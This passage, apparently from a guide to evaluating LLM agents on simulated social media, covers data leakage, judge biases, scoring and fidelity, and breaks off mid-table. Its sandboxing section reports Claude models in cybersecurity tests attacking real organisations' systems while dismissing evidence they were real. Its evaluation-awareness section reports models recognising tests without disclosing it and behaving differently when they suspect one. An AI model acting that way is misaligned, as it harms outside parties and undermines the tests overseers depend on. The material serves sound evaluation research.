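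Leakage, where an agent can see information from after the event it is predicting, is easy to overlook. SoMe's tool for searching posts by place takes a start and end time, but its tool for looking up a user takes only the user's ID and saves that person's posts. Unless Xue and colleagues removed later posts beforehand, an agent predicting whether someone will repost something could read what that person wrote afterwards, perhaps including the repost itself. In OASIS, Yang and colleagues based the users' descriptions partly on posts from the three days before each rumour, but they took the profiles and follow links from X, presumably as these stood years after the rumours had spread.

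Hiding later posts doesn't remove them from the model's training data. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) points out that models learn from large collections of web text, which include social media. This overlap between test material and training data is called contamination. SoMe is vulnerable to it because its misinformation task reuses two public datasets from 2022 that contain the correct labels. A model might have memorized that a claim was false and answer without checking anything. For the question-answering task, by contrast, Xue and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer without searching the posts.

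Contamination can also make a simulation look more realistic than it is. PolicySim combined accounts from 2020 with news from June 2022, when the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, and ran them on a model from 2024. The agents' average opinion fell quickly and then rose gradually. Huang and colleagues regard this as evidence of realism because it matched what they expected. But they had chosen headlines to shift opinion, and the model's training data probably included coverage of the real reaction. Comparing the agents' opinions with polls about an event that happened after the training data ends would give much stronger evidence.

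Testers can reduce the problem by using recent posts or inventing the events. They can also ask the model the same questions without the feed and discard any it still answers correctly.

### Clocks, limits and chance

A simulated platform needs a clock because a model can write a reply in seconds, while a person may not open the app for hours. OASIS advances in steps of three simulated minutes. Each agent has a separate probability of being active for each hour of the day. Yang and colleagues calculated each probability by dividing how often the real user posted during that hour by the figure for the most active user in the group. When they set every probability to 1, the agents acted so often that the simulation no longer followed the real spread well.

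Other simulators advance time in larger steps. *OpenIIR* (2026), a platform for research on information retrieval, uses rounds of one simulated hour by default. Each of its personas has a typical number of posts and comments per hour, a set of active hours and a delay before responding. The operator can also schedule an event, such as a news story, for a particular round.

A rate limit caps how much an agent can do in a given period. Without one, a model that posts 200 times an hour may reach more accounts than a model that posts twice, even if its posts are worse. A tester comparing how persuasive the models are would then mostly be measuring how much they post.

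Chance also affects the results. It influences the words a model generates and which agents are active, and OASIS randomly selects the posts each agent sees from a list of recommendations. Fixing the random seed, a number that determines a computer's sequence of random choices, helps researchers repeat a run. But one seed may happen to favour one model, so a fair comparison needs several seeds.

Yang and colleagues ran two OASIS simulations ten times each. The ten results were similar in the simulation with no competing posts. With 33 additional posts, the results varied more and only six of the ten stayed fairly close together, so a single run on a busy feed is weak evidence.

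### Who writes the other users' replies?

In OASIS and PolicySim, a language model with a persona, a memory and a selection of posts writes the other accounts' replies. Most OASIS experiments used Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. Yang and colleagues' instructions describe doing nothing as the usual choice and encourage agents to like posts they agree with. Such wording partly determines how active the simulated users are.

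Huang and colleagues first trained their model to reproduce real users' responses, and then to prefer those responses to alternatives it had generated itself. The trained model chose the right type of action 65.6% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the same model without this training. The results varied so much that the difference is hard to interpret.

When testers compare several models in the nurse's role, they should keep the same model in all the other roles. Otherwise, each new model changes both the nurse and her audience, and testers can't tell which caused a difference in the results. Trying more than one audience can also help, because an argument that persuades a small model may not persuade a larger one.

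### One account or four?

Researchers who control the environment can test questions that are very difficult to answer on a real network. One is whether four accounts making the same argument are more persuasive than one account because readers see several sources, or only because four accounts usually reach more people. Usman and Williamson (2026) tested this in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* by holding constant the number of times agents saw the argument.

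The Peer-Voted Social Simulation Testbed puts 12 ordinary agents through six rounds of discussion. Before the discussion, half support a proposal about social media policy and half oppose it, with varying strength. In each round, every agent sees its feed, writes a post of up to 180 characters, and updates its opinion on a scale from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support). The agents then vote on up to five of each other's posts, and the votes determine the ranking in the next round.

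Usman and Williamson compared four conditions:

- **No feed:** agents see only the topic.
- **Peer feed:** from the second round, agents see five posts by other agents, ranked by likes.
- **One source:** agents see four ordinary posts and one post from an adversarial account, which pushes everyone towards one side.
- **Four sources:** agents also see four ordinary posts and one adversarial post, but four accounts take turns to supply it.

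In the matched-exposure design, 12 agents see one adversarial post in each of five rounds, for a total of 60 views per trial in both adversarial conditions. On a real network, four accounts would normally also get more views.

The researchers ran all four conditions with seven models, four topics and four random seeds, for a total of 448 trials. The topics included labels for AI-generated content and identity checks for accounts with a large reach. The adversary argued for the proposal in two seeds and against it in the other two. The researchers compared conditions only within the same combination of model, topic and seed, and they decided on the analysis before looking at the results.

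The table gives the average differences, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The researchers analysed the three larger models separately.

| Comparison | Four smaller models | Three larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Four sources compared with one: movement towards the adversary's side | +0.057 (−0.009 to +0.125) | −0.040 (−0.113 to +0.035) |
| Peer feed compared with no feed: similarity of wording | +0.0082 (0.0043 to 0.0121) | +0.0109 (0.0069 to 0.0151) |
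| Peer feed compared with no feed: opposing agents who kept their side, in percentage points | −3.9 (−6.8 to −1.6) | −1.0 (−3.1 to +0.4) |

Four sources had no reliable advantage over one. The estimate was slightly positive for the smaller models and slightly negative for the larger ones, and both intervals include zero. Among the smaller models, it was positive for three of the four models but only two of the four topics, so it failed the standard the researchers had set in advance. If one of the 12 agents moves one step on the opinion scale, the average changes by 0.083. The higher of the two upper bounds, 0.125, equals one and a half such steps per trial. A large advantage is therefore unlikely in this system, though a small one remains possible.

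The peer feed made agents write more alike. The similarity measure runs from 0 for posts with no words in common to 1 for posts with the same words in the same proportions, and gives more weight to unusual words. The increase was small, about 0.01, but it appeared on average in every topic and in six of the seven models. The agents didn't necessarily agree more, since opponents can argue in the same vocabulary. In the smaller models, agents on the opposing side were also less likely to keep their side, but most of that effect came from Qwen 3.5 4B.

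Each comparison changes more than one thing. The peer feed adds both posts and a ranking, so either could cause any difference. Testing an unranked feed would settle which one does. The four accounts wrote four versions of the argument while the single account wrote one, so a difference there could come from the number of accounts or the number of versions. Having all four accounts post identical text would help separate the two.

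The null result doesn't mean coordinated accounts are harmless, because real campaigns can use extra accounts to reach more people or target particular groups, and the design deliberately removed those advantages. The experiment also used small open-weight models and no human participants. But it needed only a single rented graphics card, and Usman and Williamson published every post, vote and feed from the main trials, so others can check the analysis or try a different measure.

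### Keeping the agent off the real internet

An agent in a simulated test should have no way to contact real people, and telling the model that it is in a simulation isn't enough to ensure this. Its reply tool should write only to the tester's database, links should open saved copies of pages, and the computer running the test should have no connection to the internet.

Several accidents with Claude models in cybersecurity tests showed why. In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described three cases in which models had entered the systems of real organisations. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model attacked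 the real company. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case from January.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it described them mainly as operational failures, in which models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. In September, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Researchers restarted the most serious run, by Claude Mythos 5, from various points and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model's behaviour changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these cases from one at the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, where testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access.

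None of these models was acting as a social media user. An agent whose only tools read and write a local database would have much less opportunity to cause this kind of damage. But some agents also have a web browser or can run programs, and stored feeds contain many real usernames, links and company names. If the agent can reach the internet, it might send a real person an argument meant for the simulation. Testers can check every network connection before the first run, monitor the logs during the test, and replace real names with ones that don't exist elsewhere. The prompt should also state which systems the agent may use. Anthropic thinks that such a statement alone would probably have prevented some of its incidents.

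### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses three categories of clue: an artificial format, such as multiple-choice questions; material the model remembers from a known benchmark; and a context that suggests someone is testing a particular ability. A feed with exactly one disputed claim and an official link that settles it might be a clue of the third kind.

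Models can recognize an evaluation without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. Searching a model's written reasoning can therefore miss a lot of awareness, and it can also produce false positives. *Propensity Inference* (2026) reports a manual check of passages flagged by an automated scanner, in which every passage from a model outside the Claude family was ambiguous or a false alarm.

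In *SayDo* (2026), a more recent study of robot control, models given hazardous tasks appeared to suspect a test in 19% of episodes that required a single response and 6% of episodes where they acted and saw the results. These figures cover only episodes with visible reasoning, and most of the episodes where a model suspected a test came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. That model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it didn't. The suspicion may have made it more careful, but the episodes may also have differed in other ways.

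In Anthropic's incidents, models behaved more harmfully when they believed that nothing was real. Anthropic later recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation and tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5, and did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right about the simulation, so it is hard to know what they would have done on a real network. A social media agent might refuse to spread the false ambulance claim because it suspects a safety test, or agree because it thinks the readers are imaginary, so a tester can't assume that awareness always makes the results look better.

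None of these rates comes from a social media test. The nearest evidence is a set of requirements for simulations of groups. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) says that agents shouldn't know an experiment's hypothesis or design. It warns that models may recognise well-known experiments, including studies of how opinions spread, from their training data and may then behave as the theory predicts.

Some simulated platforms reveal the simulation in their instructions to the model. PolicySim's instructions begin, "The TOPIC for this simulation is". OASIS tells each agent that it is a Twitter or Reddit user and then offers it a list of functions. Testers could measure how much this wording matters by running the same feed with and without it. They could also show a model the nurse's feed and instructions and ask it to identify the study's purpose.

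## How is a run scored?

When the nurse's run ends, the tester has a trajectory, a slightly changed platform and a short reply under post 17. The tester can score the run by checking the platform's final state, comparing the reply with one a real person wrote, marking the run against a rubric, asking a model or a person to judge it, or counting likes and followers. Each method misses something, so many tests use more than one.

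### Checking the final state

A program can read the platform's database after the run and check that the nurse's account has one new reply under post 17 and follows one new account. This check uses few resources, and its result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The program should also look for changes the task didn't require, such as a deleted post, which a check for the reply alone will miss.

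The final state doesn't show how the agent reached it, so someone has to examine the trajectory to find out. If the agent guessed the two response times correctly, the database would look the same as if the agent had opened the link. Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* that a correct answer can hide flawed reasoning.

The tester can also be wrong about what counts as success. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service test. An earlier audit had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. Agents scored noticeably higher on the 26 tasks than on all 50.

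### Comparing with a recorded answer

For a factual question, the tester can write the correct answer in advance, as in SoMe. For a social media post, the closest equivalent is what the real user wrote. PolicySim compared agents' posts with real ones using BertSim, which converts each text into a list of numbers and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. Its trained agents scored 88.1 out of 100, which is less impressive than it sounds because a baseline labelled "Random" scored 74.4. BERTScore, which compares the texts word by word, separated the two much more clearly, at 58.1 and 28.6.

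The record contains only one of the many replies a person could have written. Suppose a real nurse had written, "8.1 minutes before, 8.2 after. Hardly doubled." An agent that writes "Doubled? It went up six seconds" makes the same point in the same tone but uses few of the same words. An agent that copies the real reply but swaps the two figures would probably score higher, even though it gets the facts wrong.

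### Marking against a rubric

A rubric divides the task into items. Here are two invented runs of the cycle-lane task, marked 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. In run A, the nurse's reply mentions her ward and tonight's shift. In run B, she writes five paragraphs.

| Item | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies under post 17 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives both figures correctly | 1 | 1 |
| Writes briefly and drily, as the nurse would | 1 | 0 |
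| Follows one relevant account | 1 | 1 |
| Reveals no private data | 0 | 1 |
| **Average** | **80%** | **80%** |
| **Score if the privacy item is mandatory** | **0%** | **80%** |

The average treats a privacy leak and a long-winded reply as equally bad. To prevent this, the tester can make the privacy item mandatory:

score = *m* × (number of items passed) / 5

Here *m* is 0 if the agent fails a mandatory item and 1 otherwise.

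Averaging over many runs hides the leak even more. If 19 runs are perfect and one is like run A, the average is 99%. With the mandatory item it is 95%, which still looks good. Reporting that one run in 20 revealed private data is more informative.

A pass mark can hide the same failure. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, counts a run as passed if it scores at least 0.75, so run A would pass. The pass mark also affects how the agents rank. When the researchers raised it to 0.90, the correlation between the new ranking and the original was 0.74, where 1 would mean an identical order.

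Rubrics suit long tasks with many parts, and Anthropic uses them to score simulated deceptive campaigns. But a rubric covers only what its author thought of. Under the one above, the nurse would lose no points for insulting whoever wrote post 17. Its third item also requires a judge to decide what sounds like the nurse.

### A judge's prompt

PolicySim's evaluation prompt asks a language model whether an agent is suitable to act as a "social agent". The judge receives the user's profile, the user's past posts and the agent's responses. It gives three scores from 1 to 5, followed by a final yes or no:

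- **Social engagement ability:** does the agent reply, express opinions and convey emotion in a natural and appropriate way?
- **Identity consistency:** presumably, do the responses fit the profile and past posts?
- **Robustness:** does the agent stay relevant and natural in different settings, such as debates, jokes and trending topics?

Suppose the judge gives the nurse 4, 4 and 3. A reader can't tell what separates a 3 from a 4, because the published prompt replaces the definitions with dots. A single reply also provides almost no evidence of robustness across settings.

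Huang and colleagues report engagement and robustness on a scale of 1 to 4, not 1 to 5. Their results table has no judge's score for identity consistency, but it does have a "suitability" score from 0 to 100. This score is probably the percentage of "yes" answers, because its standard deviations match what yes-or-no verdicts would produce.

| | Engagement (1–4) | Robustness (1–4) | Suitability (0–100) | Same type of action as the real user (%) |
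|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.65 | 2.31 | 2.1 | 36.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, not trained on platform data | 3.16 | 3.51 | 71.9 | 52.4 |
| PolicySim | 3.20 | 2.73 | 59.4 | 65.6 |

An engagement score of 3.20 out of 4 is only 0.55 above the random baseline's 2.65. The judge apparently rated that baseline suitable only about 2% of the time, yet scored its engagement above the middle of the scale. The judge also rated Llama 3 8B more suitable than PolicySim, although Llama matched the real user's actions less often. A model can therefore be more convincing as a social media user even when it behaves less like the actual user.

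The table has no row for real users, so it doesn't show what a perfect imitation would score. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) includes this baseline for people writing to chatbots. Its judge rated how user-like each message was from 1 to 5, and across 998 pairs, the real messages averaged 4.07 and a model's imitations averaged 2.94. A simulated user that scores 4 on that scale is about as user-like as a real one by this judge's ratings.

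### Human raters and engagement counts

Human raters are the usual standard for checking a model judge, but they cost more and often disagree. In *HumorGen* (2026), three people compared 60 pairs of jokes and agreed on only 31.7% of them. A judge's measured agreement with humans also depends on how researchers combine the raters' opinions. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

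People who read one post at a time can also miss patterns across posts. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) found that generated posts could look plausible individually while differing consistently from real ones in grammar, meaning and measurable features of the text. For example, a rater who sees only one reply won't notice if the nurse begins every reply with a question.

Engagement counts include likes, replies and followers. Social Arena tracks followers on live accounts. These counts are the only direct measure here of how other users react, but a post can attract replies because it is wrong or insulting, and an account can get more likes just by posting more. On a simulated platform, the likes come from other language models.

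A tester can correct for some of this. When PolicySim recommends a post to encourage contact between opposing users, it rates the result as follows:

reward = (difference in stance / 2) × engagement × max(0, 1 − 4 × toxicity)

Huang and colleagues rate recommendations using stance scores from −1 to 1 and toxicity scores from 0 to 1. A reaction with a toxicity of 0.25 or more gets no credit, however much engagement it represents. A tester could rate an agent's posts in a similar way, but this wouldn't catch falsehoods that are politely worded.

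### Repeating the run

If a task has 20 independent steps and every step must succeed, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the task about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To finish 80% of the time, it would need to get each step right 98.9% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to whole runs. If *p* is the chance of passing a task once, then for *k* independent runs:

- the chance of passing all of them is *p*ᵏ, often written pass^k;
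- the chance of passing at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, often written pass@k.

With *p* = 0.8 and *k* = 8, the agent passes all eight runs about 17% of the time and at least one run 99.9997% of the time. The same agent looks either very unreliable or almost perfect, depending on which figure a tester reports.

Testers don't know *p*, so they estimate these figures from a limited number of runs. With *c* passes in *n* runs, the usual estimate of pass^k is the share of groups of *k* runs that contain no failure, C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives an example with eight passes in ten runs. There are 45 ways to choose eight runs from ten, and only one avoids both failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%.

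If an agent passes eight of ten runs, its estimated chance of passing eight in a row is about 2%, far below the 17% found by raising its 80% pass rate to the eighth power. The estimate is correct on average over many repeated tests, but it varies widely from one test to the next. It would be 20% with nine passes and 100% with ten. Ten runs are too few to estimate the chance of eight passes in a row.

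Treating the steps in a run as independent is an assumption, and steps usually affect each other. If the nurse's agent mistypes a post number, it may see an error message and try again, so one failed step doesn't have to end the run. But if it invents a response time in step 3, everything it writes afterwards may be wrong.

Repeated runs may also succeed or fail for a shared reason, such as the same confusing instruction. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows mathematically that under such shared conditions, the chance of passing all *k* runs is at least *p*ᵏ, where *p* is the average pass rate. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks eight times each, and always passes eight of the tasks and always fails the other two. Its average pass rate is 80%. The share of tasks it passes on all eight runs is also 80%, not the 17% that *p*ᵏ gives. The share it passes at least once is 80% too, because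 repeating the runs doesn't help with the two tasks it can't do.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, ran each task three times. On one type of task, GPT-6 Astra's all-of-three and any-of-three scores were equal, so it either passed a task every time or failed it every time. On another type, 11 of the 13 agents passed no task all three times. Reporting which tasks an agent passes always, sometimes or never is therefore more informative than using its average pass rate *p* to estimate its chance of passing *k* times in a row as *p*ᵏ.

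Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and overall reliability had improved only slightly over two years of gains in accuracy. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) excludes runs that failed because the account ran out of credit or the test computer crashed, since those failures are not evidence about the agent.

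Which summary to report depends on how people will use the agent:

| Summary | When it is useful | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Comparing agents over many similar runs | A rare but serious failure |
| Median | A few extreme values would distort the mean | Everything in the worst half |
| Best of *k* | Someone will choose among several attempts, or the tester wants to know whether the model can do the task at all | How often it fails |
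| All of *k* | Nobody will check the agent's work, and every run has to succeed | Partial success, and differences between agents that rarely pass every run |

The median is a good summary of likes because one very popular post can distort the mean. If five posts receive 2, 3, 3, 4 and 488 likes, the mean is 100 and the median is 3. Best of *k* suits a tool that drafts eight replies for a person to choose from, but it is a poor measure of an agent that posts without approval, because the agent's bad attempts would be public too.

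### How often do model judges agree with people?

Raw agreement can make a model judge look better than it is. Suppose a person and a model judge each mark 100 replies as in or out of character, and each calls 90 of them in character. They agree that 82 are in character and that two are out of character, so their agreement is 84%. Two raters who each said "in character" at random 90% of the time would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of replies, so the judge is only two percentage points better than chance.

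Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges with human labels. On MT-Bench, where people had chosen the better of two chatbot answers, a judge with 85% raw agreement had a κ of only about 0.48. The paper attributes the gap to chance, which can explain only part of it, since 85% agreement would give a κ of about 0.78 with three equally common labels. The raw figure also leaves out pairs that people called a tie, which may account for much of the rest. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, κ ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, so the best judges were much better at finding the correct answer than at matching people's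 preferences.

Judges also do well when the criteria are concrete. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and a model marked whether responses broke specific rules. Agreement (κ) was 0.71 between the model and the people, and 0.76 between people. A judge for the nurse's privacy item might do similarly well.

A judge can agree with people on the overall verdict but not on the detailed scores. Zhou, Woo and colleagues' judge compared two ways of testing agents and chose the same overall winner as most experts in 39 of 40 cases, but it matched them only half the time on the quality of the plans. The experts preferred one method in about 80% of comparisons, so a judge that always chose that method would also have scored well on the overall verdict.

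### What model judges favour

Models used as judges can favour their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 medical questions and then rank all eight answers without knowing which model wrote each one. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did on average, with a mean gap of 1.22 places. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so the bias isn't limited to older models.

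Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no such preference once they removed the models' own wording. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 prewritten sentences, then rated one another's choices. Most rated their own choices higher, but the effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave at least 81% of their ratings to two neighbouring scores. Labels saying who had made a selection still affected its rating. On a seven-point scale, selections averaged about 4.9 when labelled "your own selection" and 4.5 when labelled "another language model", regardless of which model had made them.

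Both findings could be right if a model's preference is for familiar wording. In that case, Ansari and colleagues' result is the better guide to social media tests, where wording is much of what the judge scores. Part of the effect might also come from hard questions. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that these confuse judges whoever wrote the answer, so a fair test should compare how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours an equally wrong answer from another model.

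Some judge models prefer longer answers. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that the longer of two news summaries won 74% of the time when the judge chose a winner. This isn't all bias, since a longer summary may contain more of the story. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdicts. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested answers expanded to nearly three times their length. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred the longer version, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one. A tester whose persona writes two-sentence replies should check whether the chosen judge prefers longer answers.

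**Formatting.** Soumik also found that four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, these judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while people chose it 57% of the time. A judge with this preference might prefer a reply that looks like a report to one that looks like a social media post.

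A judge model's preference can depend on the order in which it sees the options. When Zarei and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, one judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, changed its preferred summary in 53% of pairs. The summaries were similar in quality and length, and the judges had to pick a winner, so position may have decided cases that were nearly tied. Repeating the question with the summaries in the same order doesn't reveal this bias. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B gave the most consistent answers when asked the same question again, but it was also the judge most biased by position.

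### Humour, irony and tone

Model judges are less reliable at rating whether a reply sounds like a particular person. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), people and models rated jokes from 1 to 5. Their agreement (κ) was 0.60 to 0.85 on how acceptable and how socially sensitive a joke was, but 0.13 to 0.19 on whether it was consistent with the character telling it. Whether a reply keeps the nurse's dry tone would be a judgment of this last kind.

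A model that judges whether a line fits a character should at least be able to recognise who is speaking. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models short dialogues from novels, scripts and videos and asked them to choose the speaker from four or five descriptions. The best model was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people. The researchers had removed dialogues that another model found easy, which makes the gap look larger than it would be in ordinary conversation. The models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier.

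The judge in *HumorGen* matched the human consensus on humour in 58.3% of pairs. Because people agree with each other so rarely, it is hard to know how much better a judge could do.

Irony is harder to judge because the intended meaning differs from the literal one. *Puns Lost in Translation* (2026) cites evidence that judges tend to accept assumptions built into a question when they interpret humour. A judge asked how the nurse's irony works may find irony in a sincere reply. A more neutral question would ask whether the reply is sincere, ironic or unclear.

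### What helps

Testers can show each pair twice in opposite orders and accept a winner only if the judge chooses it both times. Zarei and colleagues let judges call a pair equal and made them assess each criterion before deciding. These two changes reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%, which shows that the judges became more consistent but not necessarily more accurate.

Soumik compared model judges' choices with human choices, combining order swaps with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people rose by 11.5 percentage points, but the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were too small to rule out chance. The best result was 71% agreement (κ = 0.55).

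**Controlling length.** When Zarei and colleagues held summaries to a fixed fraction of the article's length, the longer summary's share of wins fell from 74% to 57%. A tester can't always fix the length of social media posts, because choosing the right length is part of acting in character.

Chae and colleagues' results are a good reason to hide who wrote an answer, but neither hiding names nor using a rubric is enough to stop judges from favouring their own answers. Ansari and colleagues' judges did so with the names hidden, whether or not they had a rubric.

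Ansari and colleagues recommend judging with a panel of models from different companies, which should reduce the effect of each model's preference for its own output. A panel isn't necessarily more accurate than a single judge. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), the majority vote of three models had a κ of 0.74 with the human consensus, compared with 0.75 for the best single model. Agreement also ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 depending on the criterion, so testers should check agreement separately for each rubric item.

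Even with these measures, a tester needs to compare the model judge with people on the same kind of post. For the nurse, three people might mark 100 replies. The tester would then calculate κ for each item and use the model judge only on items where it agrees with the people about as well as they agree with each other. Software can check the figures and the follow without a judge.

### When a test stops separating models

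A test is saturated when the best scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates models. Scores may also bunch together well below 100% if the test contains errors or human raters disagree. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 agreed with people almost equally well (κ = 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46). MT-Bench therefore didn't show the improvement over two years of development that appeared on JudgeBench, where the same three models scored 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61.

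Harder tasks are the obvious way to distinguish agents that pass nearly every run, but a stricter score can also help. For example, two agents that pass 95% and 99% of their runs look almost the same, but if the runs are independent, they pass eight in a row 66% and 92% of the time.

### Reporting task success, fidelity and harm

To combine task success, fidelity and harm into one number, a tester must decide how much weight to give each. A company that wants help with its account and a researcher who wants a realistic nurse would choose different weights. Sometimes it is even unclear whether task success should raise or lower the combined score. If the task is to spread the false ambulance claim, an agent with a higher task score is more dangerous.

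Rabanser and colleagues average several aspects of reliability but leave safety out, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time would still have a high average. They score safety separately, as 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. The same agent would still get 0.99 by that formula, so testers also need to report how many serious violations there were.

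*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping measures separate and setting a minimum for each before the runs begin. Setting the minimums first prevents a tester from choosing a standard because a favoured agent meets it. The results should still appear side by side, so that readers can see when an agent leaked no private data only because it did nothing.

For the nurse, a tester might report that the agent completed the task in 41 of 50 runs, that raters found 30 of the replies in character, and that none revealed private data. With no leaks in 50 independent runs, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 6%. At that rate, an account that posts ten times a day would leak something about every other day.

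## Do agents behave like the people they are told to be?

The nurse in the cycle-lane example is invented, so there is no real behavior to compare with the agent's. To measure fidelity, researchers start with real people. They record what each person did, build a persona from that person's survey answers or old posts, and show the agent the same posts the person saw.

### Predicting a person's reactions

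Bojic, Felfernig and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Predict Social Media Reactions but Do Not Outperform Text Classifiers*, surveyed 1,511 people in Serbia and recorded their reactions to social media posts. Each person reacted to 56 posts, according to *Can you out-predict the AI?*, the first author's page about the study. The researchers turned each person's answers about age, region, politics, trust in institutions and tastes into prompts at three levels of detail, and gave each prompt to 27 models. Across the 122,391 combinations of person, prompt and model, the models predicted about 6.85 million reactions.

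In the first part of the study, the agents predicted whether a person would like, dislike, comment on, share or ignore a post. They were right 70.7% of the time, and the best model beat the worst by 13 percentage points. The 70.7% is hard to interpret without knowing how common each reaction was, since always predicting the most common one might have scored nearly as well.

The second part allowed only "like" or "dislike" and used a score that corrects for lucky guesses, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

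MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

Here *TP* and *TN* are the numbers of likes and dislikes the agent predicted correctly, *FP* is the number of dislikes it mistook for likes, and *FN* is the number of likes it mistook for dislikes. A perfect agent scores 1, and one that guesses randomly or always answers "like" scores about 0. The agents scored 0.29. If likes and dislikes were equally common, and the agents made both kinds of mistake equally often, a score of 0.29 would mean they were right about 64.5% of the time.

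A much simpler program, which plays no character and does no reasoning, did better, with an MCC of 0.36, or about 68% under the same assumptions. It uses TF-IDF, which gives each word in a text a weight that is high if the word is frequent in that text and rare in others. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then estimates from known reactions how much each word raises or lowers the chance of a like. The best agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, had an MCC 0.064 lower than the program's. The program's probabilities were also much better calibrated, meaning closer to how often people actually liked the posts.

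The classifier read the same persona and post as the agent and predicted better, so the words alone contained enough information to beat the agent's score of 0.29. That score therefore doesn't show that the agent had put itself in the person's place. The agents did beat another baseline that used only facts about the person, so they had learned something from the text of the posts.

The comparison somewhat favors the classifier, because it was trained on recorded reactions and the agents were given none. The classifier is probably the better choice for a researcher with thousands of recorded reactions, but the agents may still be useful to one who has none and so can't train a classifier.

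The agents were also right more often about positively framed posts (67.9%) than negatively framed ones (54.8%). A platform that wanted to know how users would react to a new rule would therefore get less accurate predictions about who would object than about who would approve.

### Writing as a real user

In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (2025, presented at EACL 2026), Münker, Schwager and Rettinger divided imitating X users into three tasks: writing a politician's post on a given topic, writing an ordinary user's reply to a post, and predicting whether a user would reply at all. Their data come from political discussions in the first half of 2023, with about 18.7 million posts and replies in English and 340,000 in German. They kept only the most active users because the method needs many examples from each person.

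Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024, generated the texts for the writing tasks. It either received a description of the user or examples in its prompt, or was fine-tuned (trained further) on what real users had written. Its texts were then compared with the real ones. BLEU measures how many words and phrases two texts share, from 0 to 1. The sentiment score is the correlation between the sentiment of the real and generated texts.

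| | English posts | English replies | German posts | German replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, prompted | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
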